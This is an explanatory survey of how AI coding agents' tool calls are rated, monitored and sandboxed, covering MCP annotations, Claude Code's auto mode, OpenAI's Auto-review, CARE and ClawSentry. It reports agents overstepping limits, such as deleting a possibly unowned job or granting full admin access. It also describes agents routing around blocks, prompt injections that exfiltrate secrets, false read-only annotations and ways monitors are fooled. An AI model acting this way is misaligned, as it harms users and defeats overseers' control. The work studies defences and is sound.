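All four annotations are hints, and a tool's author can mark it as read-only even if it deletes files. The July 2026 specification requires clients, meaning the software on the agent's side, to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the standard's C# software kit, says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

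Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, reviewed the original proposal and thought annotations would be very useful if a client could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

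Hosmer's position on safety decisions follows almost directly from the defaults. Every default is the cautious value, so an author who changes one can only make the tool look safer. A client that ignores an unknown server's annotations therefore loses some convenience but no protection. Annotations are much more useful on a company's internal server, because the people who wrote them answer to the same employer as the people who rely on them.

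Actual clients are less careful than this. According to the maintainers, many servers ship without annotations, clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, and most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install. Docker's agent, for example, labels a call safe if the tool has a read-only annotation. Its "balanced" mode runs safe calls without asking, as does "restricted", the mode for unattended work, which otherwise denies any call that no rule covers. A false read-only annotation therefore gets a tool past both modes unless a rule or another check intervenes. Docker warns that these permissions help against accidents but aren't a security boundary, and recommends its sandbox for isolation.

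Accurate annotations also have a limit, because a tool's risk can depend on the other tools in the session. The maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. They draw on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions in one message and send out the contents of other messages, even if every tool involved is accurately annotated.

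A client could use `openWorldHint` to detect such a combination. Once the agent has read outside content, the client could require approval for any tool that sends data out. Several proposed annotations would make this easier by marking sensitive data or untrusted output. The rule would still depend on servers labeling their tools accurately, and the maintainers advise using network controls or a sandbox where a guarantee is needed.

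### Rating the call instead of the tool

Names, keywords and annotations usually give one rating to a tool rather than to each call an agent makes. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, October 2026) instead rates each call together with its arguments. The scheme was designed to help a small model on a user's device decide which steps to pass to a larger one. Its tiers depend on how easily someone could reverse the action and how much it affects.

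| Tier | Kind of call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads and changes nothing | Search for calendar events within a date range |
| R1 | Makes a small, reversible change | Create an email draft without sending it |
| R2 | Is visible to outsiders, or affects money or privacy | Share a file with someone outside |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file |

Younesi notes that the same tool can be R0 for a narrow read and R2 or R3 when the arguments widen its reach, and contrasts a narrow read with a bulk export. To see the difference, imagine a customer database with a tool called `search_customers`. An agent answering a support question might make this call:

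```json
{
  "name": "search_customers",
  "arguments": { "contact": "ana@example.com", "limit": 1 }
}
```

The same tool would also accept this one:

```json
{
  "name": "search_customers",
  "arguments": { "limit": 250000, "fields": "all" }
}
```

The first call returns one customer's record, while the second returns everything the company holds about a quarter of a million people. That data is then in the agent's session, where a mistake or a prompt injection could expose it. A rule that allows `search_` tools on this server permits both calls. Both would be low risk in Tatsat and Shater's keyword tiers, because a search is a lookup. The server's author could truthfully mark the tool as read-only, because neither call changes the database.

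Checking the arguments helps only if the scheme checks them for the right thing. Under the formula of Pan and colleagues, the bulk export scores 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, because its name contains a safe word and its arguments contain no personal data. The narrow search scores at least 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.8, or 0.72, because its arguments contain a customer's email address, which counts as an outside target. The rule score therefore ranks the harmless search above the dangerous export, because it measures the personal data that goes into the tool and misses the data that comes out, which is what makes an export dangerous.

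Younesi's tiers would put the first call at R0 and the second, an export, at R2 or above. The second rating takes some interpretation, because the written definitions describe R2 as a kind of change and an export changes nothing. A rater has to treat the loss of privacy as the relevant effect.

Someone also has to decide which of each tool's arguments matter. A schema can show that `limit` is a whole number, but not that 250,000 is far too many for a support question. Younesi wrote fixed rules for an environment with 20 tools for calendars, email, files and search. Doing the same for the 968 tools in the NVIDIA data would be a large job, and a server's author could later add an argument that the rules don't cover.

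Some arguments are small programs. The protocol's specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and the text of a query and sends the query to a database. The server specifies that the region, but not the query, should appear in a header of the web request. A gateway that reads only headers could detect where the query will run, but not whether it looks up a row or deletes a table. To judge the query, the check has to parse the database language, much as Claude Code parses shell commands.

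The products differ in how far they let developers write such rules. Docker's rules can allow file edits only within one folder, or require several arguments to match at once. Anthropic doesn't offer allow rules based on a single argument's value, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. For outside tools, Claude Code supports argument rules only as deny rules that a developer passes on the command line. These rules never match an argument that the model leaves out, so they can't catch a deletion that is dangerous because it has no filter. An organisation can close this gap with a hook, a program of its own that Claude Code runs before each tool call. The hook can read all the arguments and refuse any deletion that lacks a filter.

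The protocol may eventually help. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is considering whether servers should work out some annotations at the time of the call instead of declaring them in advance. A server could then report that a particular search will return 250,000 records, though the client would still have to trust the server.

There is little evidence so far that these finer ratings improve decisions. Younesi compared the handoff system with and without its risk information on 52 test steps, allowing both versions the same number of handoffs. Both completed 82.7% of the tasks. The version with risk information carried out two wrong actions rated R2 or higher, and the version without it carried out three. Younesi rightly treats a difference of one action as inconclusive. He also describes the tiers as a research annotation that shouldn't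 decide what an agent may do.

### What a model learns from labels based on names

A keyword scheme is an easy way to label data for training a model, in the hope that the model will learn the underlying idea of risk. Tatsat and Shater built their keyword tiers for this purpose. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model just before it acts, to predict whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the tool's keyword tier.

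They tested it on held-out sessions from the same dataset. The table below compares the results for two models with the score of a classifier that always answers "low".

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's agreement with the labels | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Agreement from always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls that the probe rated high | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |
| High-risk calls that the probe rated low | 17 of 69 | 21 of 89 |

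The probe's accuracy is barely better than that of always answering "low", because nearly nine in ten calls in the test have that label. The probe finds most of the high-risk calls, while always answering "low" would find none, but it still rates about a quarter of them low. This version of the probe uses features that another program extracts from the model's internal numbers and that people can try to name. A probe on the unprocessed numbers did better, with 94.0% and 96.3% agreement.

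All these figures measure agreement with the keyword scheme. The scheme assigns each tool to one tier, so a call to `python_exec` that adds two numbers is labelled high risk, and a call to `run-code` that erases a folder is labelled medium. If the probe rated the second call high, the test would count that as an error, and training would push the probe away from such answers. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but a mistake attached to a tool's name recurs every time the tool appears, so a model can learn it. Testing on new sessions doesn't expose the problem, because the test labels come from the same keywords.

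Tatsat and Shater think the probe has learned more than names. The features that most influenced its risk ratings concerned passwords, logins and accounts, which suggests to them that it uses the surrounding context to judge an action's consequences. This is possible, and the probe does read the context. But a probe that had learned only the keyword scheme would also rely on features about passwords and accounts, because the high tier includes `modifypassword`, `forgotpassword`, `registeruser` and `deleteaccount`. The pattern is also much clearer in Gemma, where all five leading features they list fit it. In GPT-OSS only one does, and another concerns motivation and overcoming challenges.

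They acknowledge that the labels are weak and call the tiers heuristic. They also say that, because no universal standard exists for a tool's consequences, the risk probe is more sensitive than their other probe, which predicts whether the model needs a tool at all. When they applied the risk probes to tools from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, agreement fell to between 44% and 53%.

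One session from that benchmark shows why the drop is hard to interpret. An agent placed a share order, looked up its details, cancelled it, checked the account and opened a support ticket. The GPT-OSS probe rated all five actions high risk. The benchmark's labels rated placing the order high, the two lookups low, and the cancellation and support ticket medium. The probe may have been wrong to rate the account lookup high, perhaps because account words were associated with the high tier in training. But its rating of the cancellation may be more accurate than the label, since a cancelled trade can be hard to restore at the same price. The labels can't show which rating is correct, because they came from another heuristic mapping of tools to tiers.

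A modest set of calls rated by people who could see the arguments would be more informative. It should include pairs like the two customer searches, which use the same tool but differ in risk. A probe that had learned only the labelling scheme would rate both calls in a pair about the same.

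## The case for a second model that judges each action

Rating each call by its arguments would separate the two customer searches, but it wouldn't show whether anybody had asked for the export. Suppose an agent is about to run `git push --force`, which replaces a branch's history on a shared server with the agent's version. If the developer has just written "force-push this branch", the command is what they asked for. If they wrote "clean up the PR", it may wipe out a colleague's work. The program, arguments and branch can be identical in both sessions, so a rule that checks only the command has to treat both the same way.

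In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user hadn't said which job, and the one it picked could have belonged to someone else. In a later incident reported by Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Engineers often grant cloud roles, but this one was wrong because it went far beyond the request.

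Harm also depends on what the action would affect. `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which can destroy a day's work if there are unsaved changes but is otherwise harmless. Pushing a company's code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public repository leaks it.

Rules could use some of these facts, because ordinary software can look them up. But a fixed rule can't read a user's request and decide whether it covers a particular action, which is the best reason to include a model in the check. A model can also connect one action with another. The command `python fix.py` gives a rule almost nothing to check, but a monitor that has already read the agent's edits to `fix.py` can judge what the script will do.

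### Which actions reach the monitor in auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, the learned monitor (Anthropic calls it the classifier) comes after the written rules. Suppose a developer has saved two allow rules, `Bash(npm test)` and `Bash(python*)`, and now types "fix the failing checkout tests, but don't push yet".

| Action | How Claude Code settles it |
|---|---|
| Read a source file in the project | Read-only, so it runs |
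| Edit a source file in the project | An edit inside the project folder, so it runs |
| `npm test` | The narrow allow rule matches, so it runs |
| `python scripts/load_data.py` | Goes to the monitor, because auto mode suspends the broad Python rule |
| Edit a file in a protected location | Goes to the monitor, even if an allow rule matches |
| `git push` | Goes to the monitor, which should block it because of the developer's instruction |

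When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any code. These include rules that allow all shell commands, any script run by an interpreter such as Python, or package managers' run commands. If these rules stayed active, the monitor would never receive the commands most able to do damage. Claude Code restores the rules when the session leaves auto mode.

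Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that many of those rules covered every Python or Node script. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let it run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One user had a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with safeguards switched off.

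Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules can't be complete. Even a narrow rule can approve a dangerous flag or file that its author didn't think of. Anthropic therefore offers a setting, `classifyAllShell`, that suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on. The monitor then reviews nearly all shell commands, and each one it reviews has to wait for the model's decision.

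Edits inside the project skip the monitor because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control. This saves many model calls, but an edit can do harm before anyone inspects it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because of these unmonitored edits.

### What the monitor reads

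Claude Code passes the monitor the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. The monitor also receives `CLAUDE.md`, a file in which developers keep standing instructions for Claude. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls. It also removes the `description` field from the earlier `npm test` request, because the agent wrote it.

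Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. An agent trying to delete something might write that the user has implicitly approved the deletion, or that the target is certainly its own, and a monitor that reads this may accept it as true.

An attacker's text usually enters a session through tool results. If an agent obeys a planted instruction to send out the project's passwords, the monitor receives a command that sends them to an address the user never mentioned. That is reason enough to block the command, and the monitor hasn't read the text that misled the agent.

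Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. The user's messages therefore seem to help mainly by preventing false alarms, while slightly reducing detection. This complicates the argument for giving the monitor context, because a user's request gives it more reasons to approve an action as well as more reasons to refuse it.

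Removing tool results also removes evidence that the monitor sometimes needs. If an agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Similarly, an agent can run a command to check whether a repository is public, but the monitor doesn't receive the answer because it is a tool result. Anthropic's own software now supplies some of the missing facts. Besides looking for unsaved work before a destructive git command, auto mode now checks whether a push will go to a public, private or trusted repository. A developer can also write a hook that adds a note to a tool's result for the monitor to read.

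The monitor reads `CLAUDE.md` despite the general caution about outside text, so a team can write "never force push" once and have both the agent and the monitor follow it. But the file often sits in the repository, so the monitor may be reading text that a stranger wrote. Anthropic is stricter about auto mode's own settings. The monitor ignores them if they come from a project's files, because a repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

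When an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so everything it does looks authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts and the second agent's work when it finishes.

The agent still reads every tool result, but a separate probe scans each one first and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection. The two defences together don't stop every attack. Willison (2026) described tests in which auto mode let an agent start a malicious program and then, in a few runs, blocked the agent's attempt to stop it.

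### How the monitor decides

The monitor works from a long set of instructions in English. Under these instructions, it must judge what an action would do, whatever form the command takes, and treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The instructions also contain lists of rules, which Anthropic arranges in four levels.

1. A hard-deny rule blocks the action whatever the user has said. The built-in hard-deny rule covers sending private data outside the organisation.
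2. A soft-deny rule blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request applies. Force pushes, production deployments and running freshly downloaded code are in this group.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft-deny rule. Installing packages that the project already lists is one such exception.
4. The user's explicit intent can clear any soft block that remains.

The user's intent has to be specific. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push. According to Anthropic's documentation, even "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user also has to name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so a second force push needs a second approval unless the user explicitly gave standing permission.

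A developer can also tighten the rules in conversation. If the developer says "don't push", the monitor blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that its conditions have been met. But the restriction exists only in the transcript. Claude Code may condense earlier messages in a long session to save space, and if the instruction is lost, the restriction no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a restriction has to stay in place.

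By default, the monitor trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories configured when the session began. An organisation can extend this by describing its own servers, storage and code hosts in plain English, as it would for a new engineer. This is much easier than writing patterns for every internal address, but mistakes are easier to miss because a sentence can be ambiguous in ways that a pattern can't. Anthropic provides a command that asks a model to criticise the descriptions.

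### Two stages and their error rates

Careful reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, so the model reasons only about actions flagged in a first stage. In that stage, it reads the instructions and the session, then gives a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to block the action. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the second stage gives the same model the same text, but replaces the final instruction, which was to block when in doubt, with one to reason step by step before deciding. Because nearly all the input is the same, the system can reuse most of the first stage's processing.

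Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, real traffic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
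| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can release an action but never add a block. In 10,000 ordinary tool calls, it removes about 810 false alarms. It also releases some actions that the first stage would have rightly stopped, namely 39 of the 1,000 data leaks and five or six of the 52 overeager actions.

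Most developers would probably accept that tradeoff, since a tool that wrongly blocks one action in twelve is hard to work with. But the sample has only 52 actions, all of them ones that somebody noticed. If the monitor missed nine of the 52, a conventional 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says that whether it is acceptable depends on the alternative. It is a large improvement over switching off all permission checks, but probably worse than reading every prompt carefully.

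### Seeing the danger and misreading consent

Anthropic examined the monitor's misses and found that in most of them the monitor had correctly detected the danger, such as a force push, a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but had wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one kind of miss, the user had said "clean up the PR", and the monitor treated this as permission for a force push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that approval as general permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

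This monitor fails most often at reading the user's intent, which rules can't do at all, and that weakens the case for monitors. A cruder check would have done better in these cases. For example, a rule that always requires confirmation before a force push would have caught the example above without interpreting anything.

Rules and the monitor work well together because an ask rule still raises a prompt in auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, go further by denying the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletions, and letting the monitor decide within those limits. Such rules still match only the forms of a command that their author expected.

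### What has changed in auto mode

The published error rates are for an earlier version of the monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. For many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests, and Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict.

The rules have become looser in some places and stricter in others. The original rules blocked pushes straight to the main branch as a way of bypassing review. The current ones allow them in the project's own repository, though the monitor still checks their contents for secrets. The list of blocked actions has grown to several dozen entries, and now includes deleting files through a variable whose value the monitor can't determine, weakening a test that guards a security feature, and approving the agent's own code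 change. In most sessions, a refusal now names the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", but no longer includes a written reason.

Anthropic also paid for outside testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mostly by giving it more information about the repository and clearer rules on data. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Among those unseen attacks, the monitor caught about half of the ones it had missed before and missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

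The result on unseen attacks is encouraging because it suggests that the extra context helped in general, not only against known attacks. But it provides little evidence about the 17%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the overeager actions came from an agent that was trying to help.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Its reviewing agent has a narrower role than Claude Code's monitor because the sandbox handles most actions, so the agent mainly reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox.

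Trębacz and colleagues explain why they use a separate reviewer instead of asking the main agent to be careful. Training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, so it may treat a permission boundary as an obstacle to get around. The reviewer doesn't have that incentive because it has no task to finish. OpenAI can also test and improve the reviewer separately from the main agent.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists the other requests that reach the reviewer, including visits to new websites and calls to outside tools whose annotations or settings require approval. Calls to a tool that its author has wrongly marked as read-only might therefore never reach the reviewer. Rules based on annotations have the same weakness.

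The two companies disagree about what the second model should read.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Most shell commands, network requests and outside tools that no rule has settled | Requests that would otherwise pause for a person, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| The agent's prose | Removed | Includes messages shown to the user, but not hidden reasoning |
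| Tool results | Removed | Includes relevant ones |
| Missing facts | Claude Code supplies a few, such as git status | The reviewer can look them up with read-only checks, but rarely does |
| Repeated denials | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in the session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's reviewer can tell where a job's name came from because it can read the list where the agent found it. But it can also read an attacker's instructions and the agent's excuses. Anthropic's tests favoured hiding both from the monitor, at least for its own monitor and set of overeager actions. OpenAI's choice may still be sound, since a different model with different instructions may be harder to mislead.

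OpenAI says that when it uses Codex internally, the reviewer can approve a low-risk action by itself, and a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on real requests to leave the sandbox from March 2026 that OpenAI's staff had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. To test it on dangerous actions, they mostly used synthetic cases, because real traffic contains too few, and reported recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denied.

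| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Prompt injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% denied |
| All prompt injections, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% denied |
| MonitoringBench (hard version), a test of whole sessions | At least one action denied in 96.1% |

The 99.3% is the headline figure for prompt injection, and the 90.2% appears in a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most of the extra misses were deletions or changes that the reviewer judged too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with those judgments. If the judgments are right, some of the test's labels are too strict and 90.2% understates the reviewer's ability. But an attacker would still have made the agent do something the user hadn't asked for, and a deletion that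 looks minor to a reviewer may matter to the file's owner.

The 90.3% isn't comparable to auto mode's 83% on overeager actions (100% minus its 17% miss rate), because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. Codex may then look for a safer method, and inside OpenAI it found an acceptable one in more than half of cases. If the user thinks the reviewer was wrong, they can approve the exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the request again, taking the approval into account, but it can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

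OpenAI reports that both people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. They also say it isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer isn't involved.

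The April figures may now be too high or too low because Auto-review has since changed. Anthropic noted in August 2026 that OpenAI had just released a new version of it. Vaughan (2026), a commentator on Codex, reports that version 0.146.1 of the command-line program tightened the reviewer's default settings for models with strong hacking abilities.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a model

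Auto mode and Auto-review both avoid sending easy cases to their models, but they sort actions mostly by type or location. Some research systems instead sort them by how uncertain the risk is. Rules decide the actions that look clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and a model judges the rest.

In CARE's main test, the rules left 23 of 549 commands unsettled, and CARE passed those to a model. The model changed the outcome for three harmless `rsync` copies that the rules alone would have blocked. This halved the false-positive rate, from 1.82% to 0.91%, and let no additional dangerous commands through. The average check with the model took only 2.32 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three commands are too few for a statistically significant result.

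The reviewing model did much worse on another test. Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 commands in response to malicious requests, then ran the commands that passed the check in an isolated environment. With rules alone, 37.33% of the commands both passed and ran successfully. When the reviewing model checked the doubtful ones, the figure rose to 52.50%, or about 91 more harmful commands, because it released commands that the rules would have blocked.

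Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, both wrote the attacks and reviewed them, so the attacks were phrased in a way that was natural for it. It probably also happened because the model, like CARE's rules, doesn't receive the user's request or the rest of the session, which is the information that makes a second model worth having. It can only judge the same text a second time, and in CARE that judgment can only make the result more permissive, because the rules alone would have blocked every doubtful command.

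In a further experiment, CARE caught more dangerous commands when the strongest cases were left to its rules instead of being passed to the model. Switching off its override for secret and protected files increased the number of commands sent to the model from 23 to 88 and lowered the share of dangerous commands that CARE caught from 75.9% to 70.0%.

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) describes a three-tier monitor that works with several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The first tier uses rules to score each action on the tool, the target, the command, recent risky behaviour in the session, how far the system trusts the agent, and signs of prompt injection. It uses only the highest of the tool, target and command scores, so that it doesn't count one danger several times, as CARE's sum can. If an action's purpose remains unclear, a model in the second tier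 reviews it in a single step, using 25 known attack patterns. If that review is inconclusive, the action goes to the third tier, an agent that can read files and the session's history before it decides. This agent has no tools for writing files, running commands or using the network, so an attacker can corrupt its judgment but can't use it to damage the machine.

ClawSentry also limits how a model can change the rules' risk rating. The second tier can raise the rating, but it can lower it only with a separate clearance that the system validates for that particular action. It can't overturn the rules' firmest findings at all. CARE's model had no such restriction on the cases it received, and the results on the 600 generated commands show what can go wrong without one.

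Blocked agents often try another route, and a monitor that judges each action separately may not detect this. ClawSentry records what each blocked action would have done and to which target. If the agent later attempts the same thing with a different tool, ClawSentry can recognise the repetition and send the new action to the third tier. In a test of 60 sessions with malicious add-ons, switching this memory off raised the attackers' success rate from 12.7% to 19.3%.

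In 300 test runs by Wang and colleagues, the rules processed 8,310 events. The second tier reviewed 1,036 of them and the third tier 114, so the system made 1,150 model requests, or 13.8% of the number it would have made by sending each event to a model once. The share stayed between 12.2% and 15.5% when they tried five reviewing models. These runs all involved an attack, so ordinary work may need fewer reviews.

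The saving depends on using the rules to identify doubtful cases. If a rule confidently marks a dangerous action as safe, the action runs without a model checking it. ClawSentry's tests don't show how often a determined attacker could cause this, because none of the attacks were written with knowledge of its rules. Wang and colleagues say such an attacker could look for wordings that get past the first tier, but they leave testing this for later work.

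## The case for limits that do not depend on the command's text

If a rule or a learned monitor wrongly allows a command, the command can use all of the developer's access unless it runs in a sandbox. The sandbox still restricts the command because its limits don't depend on anyone predicting what the command will do.

Denying `curl` and `wget`, the usual programs for downloading files, is not enough to keep an agent off the internet. A Python script, a test suite or a package's installer can also open a connection, and the rule writer would have to foresee them all. Anthropic says a deny rule on a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". In a sandbox with no network access, none of these programs can connect, however the agent writes the command.

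A sandbox works because an ordinary program has to go through the operating system to open a connection or write to the disk, and the operating system can block it. Any programs it starts have the same limits, so the sandbox also covers the scripts behind `npm test`, which permission rules don't check. Anthropic says the boundary holds whatever the model runs, even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. It also holds whether a harmful action results from a planted instruction, an honest mistake or an overeager agent.

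Anthropic describes containment as supervising what an agent can do instead of what it does, and argues that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks. Auto mode's monitor most often fails by misreading the user's consent. A sandbox doesn't have to judge consent, though it can have bugs or badly chosen limits. Anthropic says it has put the most engineering effort into containment, and that many of its most surprising security failures happened there too.

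In a small experiment, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared an enforced limit with written instructions. The limit was a filter, containing no model, between coding agents and a mock service. Agents tried to make forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked all of them. In separate runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 cases. Two of the five blocked attempts happened in projects that included a page of rules for the agent, but attempts were too rare to show whether the page made them less likely.

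### What the operating system can limit

A sandbox can limit which files a program reads and writes and which network hosts it contacts. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands, unlike Codex's, is off until a developer or administrator turns it on. The table compares Codex's defaults, from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, with the defaults of Claude Code's sandbox once it is on.

| | Codex's default mode | Claude Code's sandbox |
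|---|---|---|
| Files it can write | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds |
| Exceptions within those folders | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` are read-only | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files and parts of `.git` are read-only |
| Files it can read | Readable unless a custom profile blocks them | Nearly everything on the computer |
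| Network | Off | No hosts until someone approves them |

The read-only exceptions prevent a command from loosening its own limits. If it could edit Claude Code's settings, for example, it could add a hook, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. Codex protects the whole `.git` folder, which holds the project's saved history, so an agent needs approval to commit. Claude Code protects only the parts of the folder that could make git run other programs, so an agent can commit from inside the sandbox.

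Reading is much less restricted. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so by default a command can read the developer's cloud passwords. The developer can block specific files, or let commands use a token without receiving it. In the second case, Claude Code gives the command a placeholder, and a proxy (a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic) replaces it with the real token only in requests to hosts the developer has chosen.

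File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that with file limits alone, a compromised agent could send out the private keys it can read. With network limits alone, it could tamper with files outside the project to escape the sandbox, and then reach the network.

### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

If most of an agent's work fits within the limits, very few actions need a risk rating. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI with Auto-review switched on.

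| What happened | Actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 | 92.8% |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 | 7.2% |
| The reviewer approved | 713 | 7.13% |
| The reviewer denied | 7 | 0.07% |

Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If people had been approving the requests themselves, Codex would have interrupted them 720 times instead of three.

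The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox ran without being labeled safe or dangerous, so it didn't matter whether a program was missing from a lexicon. Checking only the actions that leave the sandbox also reduces the number of false alarms. A check that wrongly blocked 2% of harmless actions would block about 200 if it judged nearly 10,000 of them, but only about 14 if it judged the 720 that left the sandbox.

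The snapshot sorts actions by whether they crossed the boundary, not by whether they were harmful, so some of the 9,280 could have damaged the project. Some of the 713 approvals may also have been wrong, since in tests the reviewer missed about a tenth of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox's configuration.

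The sandbox's configuration matters because widening the sandbox moves actions from the 720 outside it to the 9,280 inside it without making them safer. In the settings OpenAI published the following month, Codex can write anywhere in a folder called `~/development` and connect to OpenAI's own domains without approval, but it needs approval for unfamiliar domains. These choices are reasonable, but a company that allowed every folder and host could report that 100% of its agents' actions stayed inside the sandbox.

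A well-placed boundary still avoids many reviews. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends first adjusting the boundary, for example to include a scratch folder the agent often uses, instead of training the reviewer to keep approving the same requests.

### The cost of setting and keeping the limits

When Anthropic explained why it built auto mode, it called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Claude Code's sandbox is easy to enable on a Mac. On Linux it needs two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also require changing a security policy. On Windows it runs only inside a Linux environment, though Codex has a Windows sandbox.

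Docker, which many projects use to run databases and other services, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers ignore the sandbox's proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. On a Mac, GitHub's and Google Cloud's command-line tools may fail to verify secure connections from inside the sandbox.

The usual remedy is an exception, which brings back the problem of matching text. A developer can list `docker compose *` as a command that runs outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. Claude Code applies such exceptions only if every command on the line matches one, and a redirection to a file keeps the whole line inside the sandbox. But `docker compose` follows instructions in a project file, which the agent can edit before running the command. Anthropic warns about this and recommends making exceptions as narrow as possible.

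An ordinary allow rule can also weaken the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to rerun the command outside. If the developer has already allowed `curl *`, that rule approves the second attempt without a prompt. A strict mode turns these retries off. An administrator also has to configure Claude Code to exit if the sandbox can't start, because otherwise it runs commands without one. If the limits are too frustrating, developers may switch the sandbox off, which Trębacz and colleagues list among the risks of frequent approval requests.

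Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much restrictions cost in completed work and money. They tested 12 combinations of a model and its agent software, including several that used Claude Code or Codex, on the 89 command-line tasks of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each combination tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction:

1. The agent has administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk.
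2. The agent loses its administrator rights.
3. The agent can also reach only a fixed list of network domains and write only to a small set of folders.

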